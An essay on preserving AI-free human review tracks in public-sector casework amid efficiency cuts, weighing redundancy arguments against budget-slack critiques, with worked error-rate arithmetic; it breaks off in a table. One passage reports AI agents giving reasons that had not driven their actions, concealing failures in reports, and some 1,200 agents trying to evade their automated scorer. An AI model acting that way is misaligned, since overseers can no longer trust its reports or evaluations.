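# Keeping AI-free human review capacity through public-sector efficiency drives

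## What an AI-free review track is and why it looks like spare capacity

Government bodies decide very large numbers of cases, such as benefit claims, tax returns, permits and visa applications. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, flag suspicious ones or draft decisions. An AI-free review track is the staff, cases and procedures that let such a body keep making review decisions without its AI tools. While those tools work, the body could make the track's decisions more cheaply with them, so the track is an obvious target for anyone looking for savings.

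Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs something close to an AI-free review track. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and in 2024-25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to an officer, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the referral carries no risk score and no sign that the model produced it. DWP also mixes in requests from a random control group, so an officer cannot safely infer that the model flagged a case just because it was referred.

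These officers do unaided review, meaning that a person reviews the case without seeing or using AI output on it. This is not yet an AI-free review track, because the model still chooses most of the cases they see, and DWP describes the random cases as a safeguard against bias and a benchmark for the model, never as a standby. If the model stopped, DWP would have to handle about 27,000 advances a week (1.4 million a year) without it. DWP once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, but it now calls checking everyone's circumstances in advance inefficient in its fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell how much of the weekly load the present officers could absorb, because DWP withholds the number of referrals. The only public clue is a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the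 cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, which puts the number of high-risk requests that officers rejected at around 7,000 in three years. To turn this arrangement into an AI-free track, DWP would need enough officers for a stated share of the load, a way to send them cases without the model, and practice in switching over.

The British case will not stay unusual for long. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP had one machine learning model in use and four more in development and testing. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI to analyze cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US federal food benefit. The states have a strong motive because, under a new federal law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more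 will eventually have to pay up to 15 percent of the benefits themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. A state official told legislators that Michigan aims to review more cases than before, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

### What does not count as a track

The usual answer to worries about AI in casework is to keep a person at the end of the process. In July 2026, officials of the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace their human claims processors, while a member of Congress said that some employees were reporting incorrect information from the claims tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The officials' assurance that people will remain leaves open whether those people could decide a claim with the tool switched off.

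There is good reason to doubt that approving AI output amounts to a second opinion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gathers the relevant research. People who must approve one prompt after another stop reading closely ("approval fatigue"). People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to settle near it (anchoring), and they accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias). Long use of automation also erodes the skills that checking requires. It is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, not benefits officers. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the same concern about caseworkers: if they approve the system's recommendations without reasoning about the case, the review that the law requires may hardly exist. It proposes looking for officials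 who approve faster than anyone could read or who never overrule the system. These checks would expose rubber-stamping, but they would not show that an official could decide a case from the file without AI.

An AI-free review track also differs from a right of appeal. A claimant whom DWP refuses can appeal in the ordinary way, with no separate process for cases that the model flagged. But only the person who lost starts an appeal, so nobody appeals a payment made in error or a fraud that the model missed. Claimants also cannot appeal until there is a decision, so a right of appeal does not help them when an office cannot decide claims because its system is down.

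That leaves the contingency plan, which states that staff will revert to manual processing if the AI fails. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby (2026), an Oxford computer scientist who writes about financial firms, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." For human oversight to serve as a fallback, he says, the manual path must have staff who are still competent to work without the AI and who exercise the path often enough to keep it viable. Shelby classes an AI dependency as substitutable if another model can take over, degradable if the service can continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if the service stops. An office whose manual process is no longer viable may have registered its dependency as degradable, but on Shelby's account the dependency is irreducible and the fallback is "fictional".

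Shelby supports this with stylized examples and does not count fallbacks that failed, so his paper does not show how common fictional fallbacks are. But the core of the claim hardly needs data, because nobody can carry out a plan that relies on people who have left. The law mostly allows such plans. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined American continuity rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks, and found that they cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but none requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The European Union's AI Act states only that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

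### The vocabulary of staffing and cuts

Suppose an office needed 100 officers to decide its claims before it bought an AI tool, needs 60 with the tool, and employs 70.

The ten extra officers are organizational slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum needed for current output. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a task, so that it still gets done if one way fails. If all 70 officers work through the tool, the office has slack but no redundancy, because a tool failure stops everyone. If ten of them can decide claims from the file alone, the office has both, but only for about a tenth of the load, because handling all of it without the tool still takes 100 officers. People in a budget meeting can easily miss this difference, because in both cases the office appears to have ten posts too many.

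An efficiency drive is a government-wide campaign to cut posts or spending while keeping required services. Slack, or spare capacity, is an obvious target. Busch (2002), in *Slack in public administration*, observed that many techniques of new public management, the movement to run public bodies more like businesses, are intended to reduce slack. Posts can be cut by decision or lost through attrition. In the US federal government, the formal procedure for abolishing posts is a reduction in force (RIF). Attrition occurs when people resign, retire or transfer and the office does not fully replace them. It can end a review track without anyone deciding to close it, particularly where the officers who learned the work before the tool arrived are also the ones nearest retirement.

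A law can protect the track through a statutory mandate or a staffing floor. A statutory mandate is a duty, office or capability required by a law that the legislature has passed. Efficiency drives promise to keep required services, so the track is better protected if a law names it as one. A staffing floor is narrower. It sets a legal minimum number of filled posts, unlike a minimum budget, which an office can meet while leaving posts empty or spending the money on software.

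### What the track is for

The most obvious use for an AI-free review track is during an outage, which can happen without an attack. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US security officials told a House committee in November 2026 that a run of nationwide digital disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching. Agencies can also lose access to AI without a technical fault. On February 27, 2026, the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced that it was removing the AI company Anthropic from the government's shared AI platform on the president's orders. It reversed the step after a court injunction four weeks later (GSA, 2026). In June, the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, according to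 Perez, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1.

A sceptic will point out that agencies in the first of these disputes switched AI suppliers instead of going back to people. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using Anthropic's products and joined the Pentagon in switching to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). A second supplier also provides redundancy, and is probably the less expensive option when an agency loses a general-purpose chatbot. It helps less when the problem is in something both suppliers depend on, such as the office's own network. DWP built its model in-house, so it has no supplier to lose, but the model still needs a live feed of claims data.

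The track also guards against work that drifts beyond what the tool was tested on. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time and the availability monitors show no fault, but the scores get steadily worse. No outage plan is triggered because nothing has gone down. DWP's fairness assessment shows how people can catch this kind of weakness, whether or not drift caused it. The model referred claimants in some age groups more often than those in the comparison group, yet officers confirmed fewer of those referrals as correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while officers rejected the two groups' referrals at equivalent rates. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and decided to retrain it. The comparison was informative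 because the officers had not seen the scores. If they had seen the scores and deferred to them, they would have confirmed the model's mistakes as correct.

It is also doubtful whether AI tools can be trusted to check themselves or each other. A fraud classifier that outputs a probability has little room to mislead anyone about its work, but AI agents have more because they carry out many steps on their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or filed reports that concealed failures. Perez describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. These accounts include no similar case in a benefits office. But as staff numbers shrink, it becomes more tempting to let AI do both the work and the checking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due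 to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that one US Agriculture Department official had already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". An office that doubts its tool needs some answers that it reached without it.

### Why its value is hard to see

DWP's random control group illustrates the problem. By the department's own measure, its model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, so an officer reviewing control cases finds about a third as much. Anyone ranking activities by fraud found per hour of staff time would cut the control cases first. But the threefold figure comes from those cases, and without them DWP could not show that its model beats chance. It would also be harder to notice if the model stopped doing so.

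A full track has the same problem on a larger scale. While the AI works, the track duplicates output the office already has. Its salaries appear in every annual budget, but it produces a benefit only when the AI fails. If a serious failure comes once in ten years, nine budgets out of ten will show an expense with no return. Even the tenth may not show much if the failure is a slow drift that no one is equipped to notice. Shelby describes the consequence for a firm that puts an AI assistant in front of its staffed call center. He argues that the main risk to resilience is that managers are tempted to shrink the call center below the size the fallback needs, not that the assistant fails.

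None of this proves that the benefit is real. The head of an idle department would also tell the budget office "You will be glad of us one day", and Busch notes that research on slack in public administration has concentrated on such budget-maximizing bureaucrats. A legislator or budget officer is entitled to ask whether an AI-free review track is worth its cost. What keeps such a track from being cut is a separate question, since even a worthwhile track can lose its last trained officer and never have the vacancy filled.

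## The case that redundant review makes government more reliable

The main argument that a redundant review track can be worth its cost came to public administration from engineering. Martin Landau, a political scientist, began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot told him afterwards that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system", which is why it performs reliably and can adapt when a part fails. He thought that public agencies needed the same redundancy and that reformers were removing it.

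The reformers' ideal was no duplication at all. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the 1960s. Its analysts were to lay out every weapons project, find overlaps, such as separate fighter aircraft for the Navy and Air Force, and replace them with a single best solution. This works if the analysts know which solution is best, but Landau thought organizations often act as if they know when they do not. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces, he warned that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" nobody could detect error. On this view, a second part is a backup in case the first one breaks and also lets people find out when the first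 one is wrong. The random control cases at Britain's DWP help people find such errors on a small scale.

Landau held just as firmly to this view later. *The Arrogance of Optimism*, which he wrote with Chisholm, calls efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration". That is too strong, because an office that spends twice what it needs takes money from other uses.

Richard Cyert and James March made a milder case for spare resources in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), six years before Landau. They observed that organizational slack works as a buffer, because a firm can use it up to get through a bad year. In *Building Resilience in Public Organizations*, Van de Walle (2014) applies this idea to government and connects it to Landau's redundancy, although an office can have slack without redundancy.

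Van de Walle himself argues that when no procedure fits, people improvise from experience that the procedure manual does not record. An organization that cuts everything it is not currently using therefore loses responses it may later need, and it cannot know in advance which ones. He cites a 1992 study of Dutch social security offices in which caseworkers who used a computer while dealing with clients said they were much less inclined to talk through a disagreement. They preferred to avoid the problem or leave it to someone with more authority. Those computers were far simpler than today's AI tools, but the finding suggests that a tool can change which problems staff regard as theirs to solve.

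His paper is conceptual and offers no data of its own. He acknowledges that standard procedures help an organization react quickly to a shock, and that experience can harden into habit. An office that keeps its veterans therefore does not necessarily keep good reviewers. Citing the organization theorist Karl Weick, he reports that firefighters are most likely to be killed or injured in their tenth year on the job, when they have become less open to new information.

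### The argument step by step

Applied to casework, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every reviewer, human or machine, misses some errors.
2. Beyond some point, an office pays more to improve one reviewer than to add another.
3. The added reviewer catches some of what the first one misses.
4. The office acts on what the added reviewer finds.
5. The errors avoided in this way matter more than the added cost and delay.

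If all of this is true, the office should keep the second reviewer even though the first could handle the whole caseload. Few people dispute that reviewers miss things. The claim about relative cost is a rule of thumb from engineering, where redundancy is usually far cheaper than perfection. An office would have to check it against its own salaries and training costs. Most of the dispute is about the other steps in the argument.

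The idea that a whole can be more reliable than its parts goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) recounts that in the 1950s he was trying to design a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. Engineers later saw that redundancy also let them calculate levels of reliability they could never demonstrate in a laboratory. If each of two independent parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or one in a hundred million. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* (1985) put Landau's argument about agencies into similarly formal terms.

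If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Independent here means that a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the other no more likely. Out of 1,000 errors, the pair would let 10 through, compared with 100 for one reviewer working alone. A single reviewer would have to cut their miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent to match the pair.

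Real reviewers are seldom independent. They attend the same training, read the same incomplete file and find the same kinds of fraud hard to spot. Suppose that each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, and that 30 percent of those misses come from causes that affect both reviewers. Both then miss the same 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent of errors, which the second review doesn't catch. Each reviewer misses another 7 percent for unrelated reasons, so both miss 0.07² = 0.49 percent by coincidence. The joint miss rate is 3.49 percent, or about 35 errors in 1,000.

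On these numbers, the second reviewer is still well worth having, since misses fall by almost two-thirds. But adding reviewers of the same kind cannot lower the rate below the shared 3 percent. A third would lower it only from 3.5 percent to just over 3, while a third independent reviewer would have lowered it from 1 percent to 0.1. Once an office has two reviewers, it gains more by making them different than by adding people. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, and an office would have to find its own by counting how often its reviewers miss the same planted or later-discovered errors.

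### What a second reviewer does to good cases

The calculations so far count only errors that slip through. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both acting when one should have held back and holding back when one should have acted, which statisticians call type I and type II errors. NASA can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. A benefits office can pay a bad claim or hold up a good one, and a second reviewer affects both kinds of error.

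Suppose each reviewer also blocks 5 percent of good cases by mistake, and either can stop a payment. A good case gets through only if both reviewers pass it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time. The office holds up the other 9.75 percent, nearly double the rate for one reviewer. If both must agree before the office blocks a case, it holds up few good cases, but a bad one gets through whenever either reviewer misses it. The table gives the rates for independent reviewers.

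| Rule | Errors missed | Good cases held up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to block | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Because most cases are good, even a small percentage of them held up by a second reviewer can far outnumber the extra errors caught. If 5,000 of 100,000 claims contain an error, adding a second reviewer with the power to block catches 450 more errors but holds up about 4,500 more good claims, roughly ten for each extra error caught. That trade-off may be reasonable if an error means an unsafe aircraft part, but it is a poor one if the good claims come from people waiting for money to buy food.

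Von Neumann's majority vote does better than a single reviewer on both counts, and it doesn't have to triple the work. The office can send a case to a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which in this example happens in about one case in ten. It then does a little over two reviews per case on average, though people whose cases are disputed wait longer.

Under DWP's arrangement, which belongs in the third row of the table, a model flags a request and an officer confirms or rejects the flag. This protects claimants from the model's false alarms. But apart from the random control cases, officers do not see requests the model cleared, so they cannot catch fraud it misses. An office that wants people to catch an AI tool's misses has to show them cases the tool has cleared.

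Duplication can also burden people outside the office. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not in a straight line. Contractors who answer to several overlapping authorities face a heavier burden than a claimant whose file two officers read, because the second officer need not ask the claimant for anything. The claimant's burden would grow if the second officer demanded the same documents again.

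### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Engineers have learned from experience that supposedly separate parts often fail together. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The Ariane 5 rocket had a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. On its first flight, in 1996, a number too large for the computers to handle made both shut down within milliseconds of each other. Downer also describes an airliner on which the same mechanics had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each.

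Reviews in government offices can fail in the same ways. Two officers who rely on the same wrong earnings record will make the same wrong decision, as the two Ariane computers did. If one trainer has taught the whole team to misread a rule, they will all make the same mistake, just as all three engines were missing their seals. An AI model that learned from officers' past decisions may well have learned to overlook what they overlooked, so pairing a person with a machine does not by itself make their reviews independent.

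Engineers respond by making the parts different. They may give the same task to separate design teams, or build instruments that work from different inputs, as aircraft do when they measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer reports experiments in which differently designed backups improved safety more than identical ones did, but less than fully independent ones would have. People with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs, and when the environment is unusual, every part is exposed to it.

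I take this as a correction to the sums, not a refutation of them.

Even if half of all misses had a shared cause, two reviewers who each miss 10 percent would jointly miss 5.25 percent, still about half of what one misses alone. The damage comes when an office plans for the 1 percent they would jointly miss if their misses were independent.

### Reviewers who relax, and safeguards that backfire

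Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a game-theoretic model in which a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy aims and chooses how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. Redundancy helps the principal most when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's, and less if even one agency has similar aims.

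If one careful reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, two independent reviewers who slack off will still do better as long as each misses less than about 32 percent, since 0.32² is roughly 0.1. If 30 percent of their misses have a shared cause, that limit falls to about 24 percent. Mild slacking therefore wastes some of the second salary without making the office less reliable, but shared causes reduce how much slacking the office can tolerate. An office can also make slacking harder by recording each reviewer's decision separately before either sees the other's.

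Ting adds that redundancy can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that does it badly. With AI, this may still be a reason to keep a second reviewer, because an office can take work away from a poor tool only if somebody else can do it.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers. Guards might leave the work to one another, which he called social shirking. Managers who felt safer might take on more risk, which he called overcompensation.

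Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead had each new guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force became almost fully effective and stayed so. He found no public data showing which assumption is right, and recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. He added that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which protects against insiders.

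Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms one at a time in *How a System Backfires*. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew. Neither shirking nor overcompensation alone caused this reversal, but shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, because managers hired still more guards to compensate. Security recovered when the capacity to supervise guards grew along with their number. The simulation uses assumed values, so it can show which mechanisms can do harm but not how often they do.

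Infiltration matters less in a benefits office than at a nuclear site, though every extra person with access to claimants' files could leak them or take a bribe. Overcompensation is the greater worry. Downer, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, recounts that NASA knew the seals on the space shuttle's boosters were troublesome but was reassured that each had a backup. An agency could similarly accept a weaker AI tool because human reviewers back it up, and then let the reviewers' skills lapse because the tool seems to work.

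Extra parts can also do damage directly. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion. Four engines are less likely than two to all fail at once, but they offer more chances of an explosion, so the risk of disaster rises from about 2.8 percent per flight with two engines to 3.9 percent with four. A second review does comparable harm when the reviewer "corrects" decisions that were right, or when files get lost between desks.

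Somebody must also decide which part to trust. In the 1989 Kegworth air crash, one engine of a Boeing 737 failed and the pilot shut down the working one. In an office, the supervisor makes this decision when the officer and the tool disagree. If the supervisor always sides with the tool, the officer's review changes nothing, however good it is.

### What tests in public bodies have found

The most direct test of redundancy in government counted against the theory. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1975 to challenge the policy information of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, found that the quality of OMB's fiscal projections did not improve once it had a rival, and often deteriorated. They also found that the two agencies shared public and private information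 and produced work of similar quality.

That last finding may explain the result, since forecasters who share information tend to make the same mistakes. But the evidence comes from one pair of agencies, and much besides the arrival of CBO changed in American budgeting and the American economy after 1975. A rival forecaster also can't block a bad forecast, whereas a second reviewer can stop a payment. The result is evidence against the belief that a second agency improves the first merely by existing, but we can learn little from it about two people who check the same claim separately.

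The rest of the evidence consists mainly of case studies. Heimann applied his theory to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, and later compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which must weigh approving a harmful drug against delaying a useful one. Schulman studied a nuclear power plant and argued that it stayed reliable by managing fluctuations in how people worked together, which preserved slack, rather than by locking everything into rules. Downer cites research on aircraft carriers that identified redundancy as a key strategy of highly reliable organizations. These studies show how redundancy can work in organizations where failure is spectacular and money is relatively plentiful. None of them measures how many errors a second reviewer catches in ordinary casework, let alone when working alongside an AI tool. Other research associates slack with lower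 performance, and it belongs in the case against.

### When the argument holds for people working beside AI

Governments did not choose most of their existing duplication for its reliability. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), cites an official count of 82 federal programs to improve teacher quality and blames congressional committees, which protect their jurisdiction by creating and keeping programs. Landau's argument does not automatically justify all 82. Anyone using it to defend them needs a reason to expect that the programs would fail separately. Doran reports such a reason for food stamps and the earned income tax credit, which relieve poverty through different systems.

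A person working beside an AI tool starts with some of this independence, because the two reach decisions in different ways, but an office can easily lose it. Suppose the tool misses 10 percent of errors, and the officer accepts 80 percent of the cases it clears without properly checking them. The officer reviews the rest and misses the usual 10 percent of errors. Together they miss 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2 percent of errors, compared with 10 percent for the tool alone and 1 percent for an independent pair.

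Hiding the tool's output removes that problem, but the officer and the tool still rely on the same file. Where the stakes justify it, the officer should be able to go back to a payslip or telephone an employer instead of relying on the tool's data feed. The officer also needs practice, because an idle backup can fail without anyone noticing. In 1995, US regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because a rarely used reserve part could stay broken and undetected for long periods, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster.

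The argument for redundant review is strongest where a missed error does much more harm than a delay, or where the office can resolve disagreements quickly enough to keep delays short. It is weak for minor, reversible decisions, where a second review may be a greater burden than the mistake.

A Boeing 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, but a small group of officers working without AI cannot handle the whole caseload during an outage. They can still protect the people who would suffer most from waiting, provided that the office has decided beforehand whose claims they will take first.

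## The case that spare review capacity is waste

A budget officer can accept that a second reviewer catches errors and still object to paying for one. The strongest form of the objection starts from the suspicion that agencies ask for more staff than they need, in which case their claim that a post is essential would be weak evidence. Checking a case twice also makes people wait longer, and officers held in reserve for an emergency could be deciding claims now. And because AI reduces the staff needed per case, each officer who works without it decides fewer cases than they could with it.

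### Why budget offices distrust what agencies ask for

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) offers a theory that supports the suspicion that agencies pad their budgets. Niskanen assumed that the head of an agency tries to maximize its total budget, because salary, power and reputation all grow with it. He also assumed that an agency offers the legislature its whole output for a single sum. The agency can therefore make an all-or-nothing offer, as a monopolist can, and the legislature will pay up to what the whole output is worth.

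In his model, each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before. The value of the last unit is a − bQ, where Q is the amount produced, so the total value is aQ − bQ²/2. The agency's minimum cost is cQ + dQ². With a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25, a competitive industry would produce 100 units. The agency produces about 167, and its budget only just covers its costs. An auditor would find no waste in how it works, although it produces too much.

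If a new tool makes the work cheaper and c falls from 75 to 50, the agency expands to 200 units, where one more unit has no value to anyone, and its budget reaches its maximum of 20,000. If c then falls to 25, neither output nor budget changes. The work now costs 15,000, and the agency keeps the other 5,000 as what Niskanen called "fat". He did not expect the agency to help find this fat, since the agency "has no incentive to either know or reveal its minimum cost function".

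AI is a tool of this kind. On this theory, an agency that already does all the reviews anyone wants will try to keep the savings from AI, and requesting an AI-free review track would be a respectable way to do that.

Niskanen's model has been tested less than its influence would suggest. In a reply to him, Miller and Moe called his later book the most influential work behind the view that bureaucracy causes overextended government. His 1968 paper contains no data on real agencies, and he conceded that critical tests of such "serious charges" were hard to devise.

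There is better evidence that agencies spend money to avoid losing it. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal procurement in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Year-end information technology projects also received substantially lower quality ratings. But in a 2013 version of the paper, they reported that the one agency allowed to carry unused technology money into the next year had no year-end spike. That suggests the budget rule was at least partly to blame, and that a legislature can change how much agencies waste without assuming that their managers act in bad faith.

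Slack can also build up where nobody is trying to enlarge a budget. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, collected cases in which organizations produced far less than they could have with the same people and equipment. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one had nearly double the labor productivity of the other. Then new managers took over the weaker one and began to improve it quickly with the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization often cut factories' unit costs by more than 25 percent through changes such as improving the layout or reducing waste.

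Leibenstein warned that his cases, most of them from factories, might not be representative. According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, the article set off a "firestorm of criticism" led by the economist George Stigler. Still, a budget officer who reads Leibenstein has good reason to ask whether nine well-organized reviewers could do the work that an agency says requires twelve. But some of the factories went back to their old methods after the advisers left, so a projected saving may not last.

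Auditors have also found a lot of duplication worth removing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) is the sixteenth in a series on duplicated, overlapping and fragmented federal programs. The report puts the savings and extra revenue from this work at about $774.3 billion. Government Executive (2026) reported that officials call the figure a "rough estimate" that combines different periods and methods. The figure also covers much more than duplication, and it is weak evidence about second reviews of individual cases.

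Niskanen's first proposed remedy was, surprisingly, more overlap. He wanted agencies to compete for the same work, with the legislature moving tasks to whichever performed better for the money, and he thought reformers increased waste by merging similar agencies. Landau had defended overlap because it exposes error, while Niskanen wanted to use it to expose cost. An AI-free review track can do a little of both. An office with no unaided reviewers left has no baseline for checking a supplier's claims about what its tool saves, and it has little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

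### What the public gives up

Even if an agency is honest about its costs, the track takes people away from other work. Suppose the office that needed 100 officers before it bought a tool, and needs 60 with it, receives 60,000 claims a year. An officer decides 1,000 claims a year with the tool and 600 without. If ten officers only train and wait, the office decides 10,000 fewer claims a year than it could, and if it has a backlog, 10,000 people wait longer.

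If the ten decide live claims without the tool, the loss is much smaller. They complete 6,000 claims a year, which six officers could complete with the tool, so the track requires four extra posts. Better AI would make unaided review more expensive even if salaries stayed the same. If a better tool let 30 officers do all the work, each would decide 2,000 claims a year. The ten unaided officers would still decide 6,000 between them, which three officers could do with the better tool, so the track would require seven extra posts.

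This is the most convincing part of the efficiency case because it doesn't depend on bad motives, but it assumes that decisions made with the tool are as good as those made without it. If the tool makes errors, some of the extra 4,000 decisions will be wrong.

Whether a second review delays payment depends on when it takes place. If an officer must approve a claim again before the office pays it, the claimant waits for both reviews. If the unaided officer reviews a copy after payment, the claimant waits no longer than before, but the office has to recover any overpayment it finds. Neither arrangement produces extra decisions, so the office again bears the full cost of ten posts. The budget officer can fairly ask what the reviewers find that would justify that cost.

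### What studies of slack have found

Research on whether spare resources help organizations gives some support to both sides. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations and argued that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls. People with too little slack lack the resources to experiment, while too much slack makes managers less strict about which projects deserve to continue. However, the best level of slack for innovation could be the wrong level for catching errors, and a budget officer cannot use the finding to tell whether an office has too much slack or too little.

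The most awkward result for defenders of spare staff is that, across 162,633 private firms in 26 European countries, more spare staff were associated with worse performance at every level in the data (Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra, 2017, *Slack Resources, Firm Performance and the Institutional Context*). The researchers had expected both spare cash and spare staff to help up to a point, but only spare cash helped, with diminishing returns. An average British firm with the mean level of spare staff performed about 25 percent better than one with a level one standard deviation higher. In Russia, which had the strongest employment protection in the sample, the difference was about 45 percent.

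Vanacker and colleagues' explanation is that managers can easily move cash, but not people, to a new use, especially where dismissal is difficult. That should worry governments, whose staff often have strong job protection.

Their measures weaken the comparison, however. They counted a firm as having spare staff if it employed more people per unit of sales than was normal for its industry and country. That would include a badly run firm where everyone was busy, or a firm with a large team of inspectors, because inspectors don't make sales. They measured performance as gross profit relative to assets, which has no close equivalent in a benefits office. Money is also a poor substitute for trained reviewers during an AI failure, because an office can't hire people who know its rules and files within days.

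Other studies of firms are more favorable to slack. Marlin and Geiger (2015), in *The organizational slack and performance relationship*, grouped firms by the mix of slack they held and found that firms with more slack did better and that different mixes could produce similar results. The meta-analysis *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* links slack to performance through firms' moves against their competitors. A tax office has no competitors, so any benefit it gets from slack must come about in another way.

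An average over ordinary years can hide how organizations with slack perform in a crisis, which matters more for standby capacity. Vanacker and colleagues cite research by Wan and Yiu, who found that slack contributed more to firms' performance during the Asian economic crisis of the late 1990s. In the public sector, *Organization Performance in Turbulent Environments* examines administrative staffing during Hurricane Rita and treats its value as depending on conditions. Its findings may not apply to caseworkers dealing with a faulty fraud model.

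Public bodies are also harder to measure. Busch questioned whether the usual concepts of slack suit them at all. A firm with too many people should eventually see its profits suffer, while a review office can look efficient for years because nobody has counted the errors it missed. A budget officer can take from all this research a warning that spare staff are costly and hard to redeploy, but not an estimate of how many unaided reviewers are too many.

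### A redesign that leaves almost no time unused

*Beyond Automation* (2025) is the fullest attempt to work out what AI means for a government's own jobs. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's Government Digital Service, used AI models to judge which tasks in civil service job adverts AI could do. In the December 2025 version, they estimated £5.2 billion in possible productivity gains from redesigning jobs and £1.1 billion in savings from jobs that AI could largely take over. Most of the benefit would therefore come from putting freed time to better use rather than keeping it as slack.

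A revision in August 2026 took this further by redesigning whole teams. The researchers assumed that every team would lose exactly one post. An AI model chose the post and then marked the tasks in the rest of the team that AI could do. It regrouped what remained into new roles and filled any spare hours with work that still needed a person. The results cover 80 teams with 1,256 posts:

| Step | Hours per week |
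|---|---|
| Original work | 46,472 |
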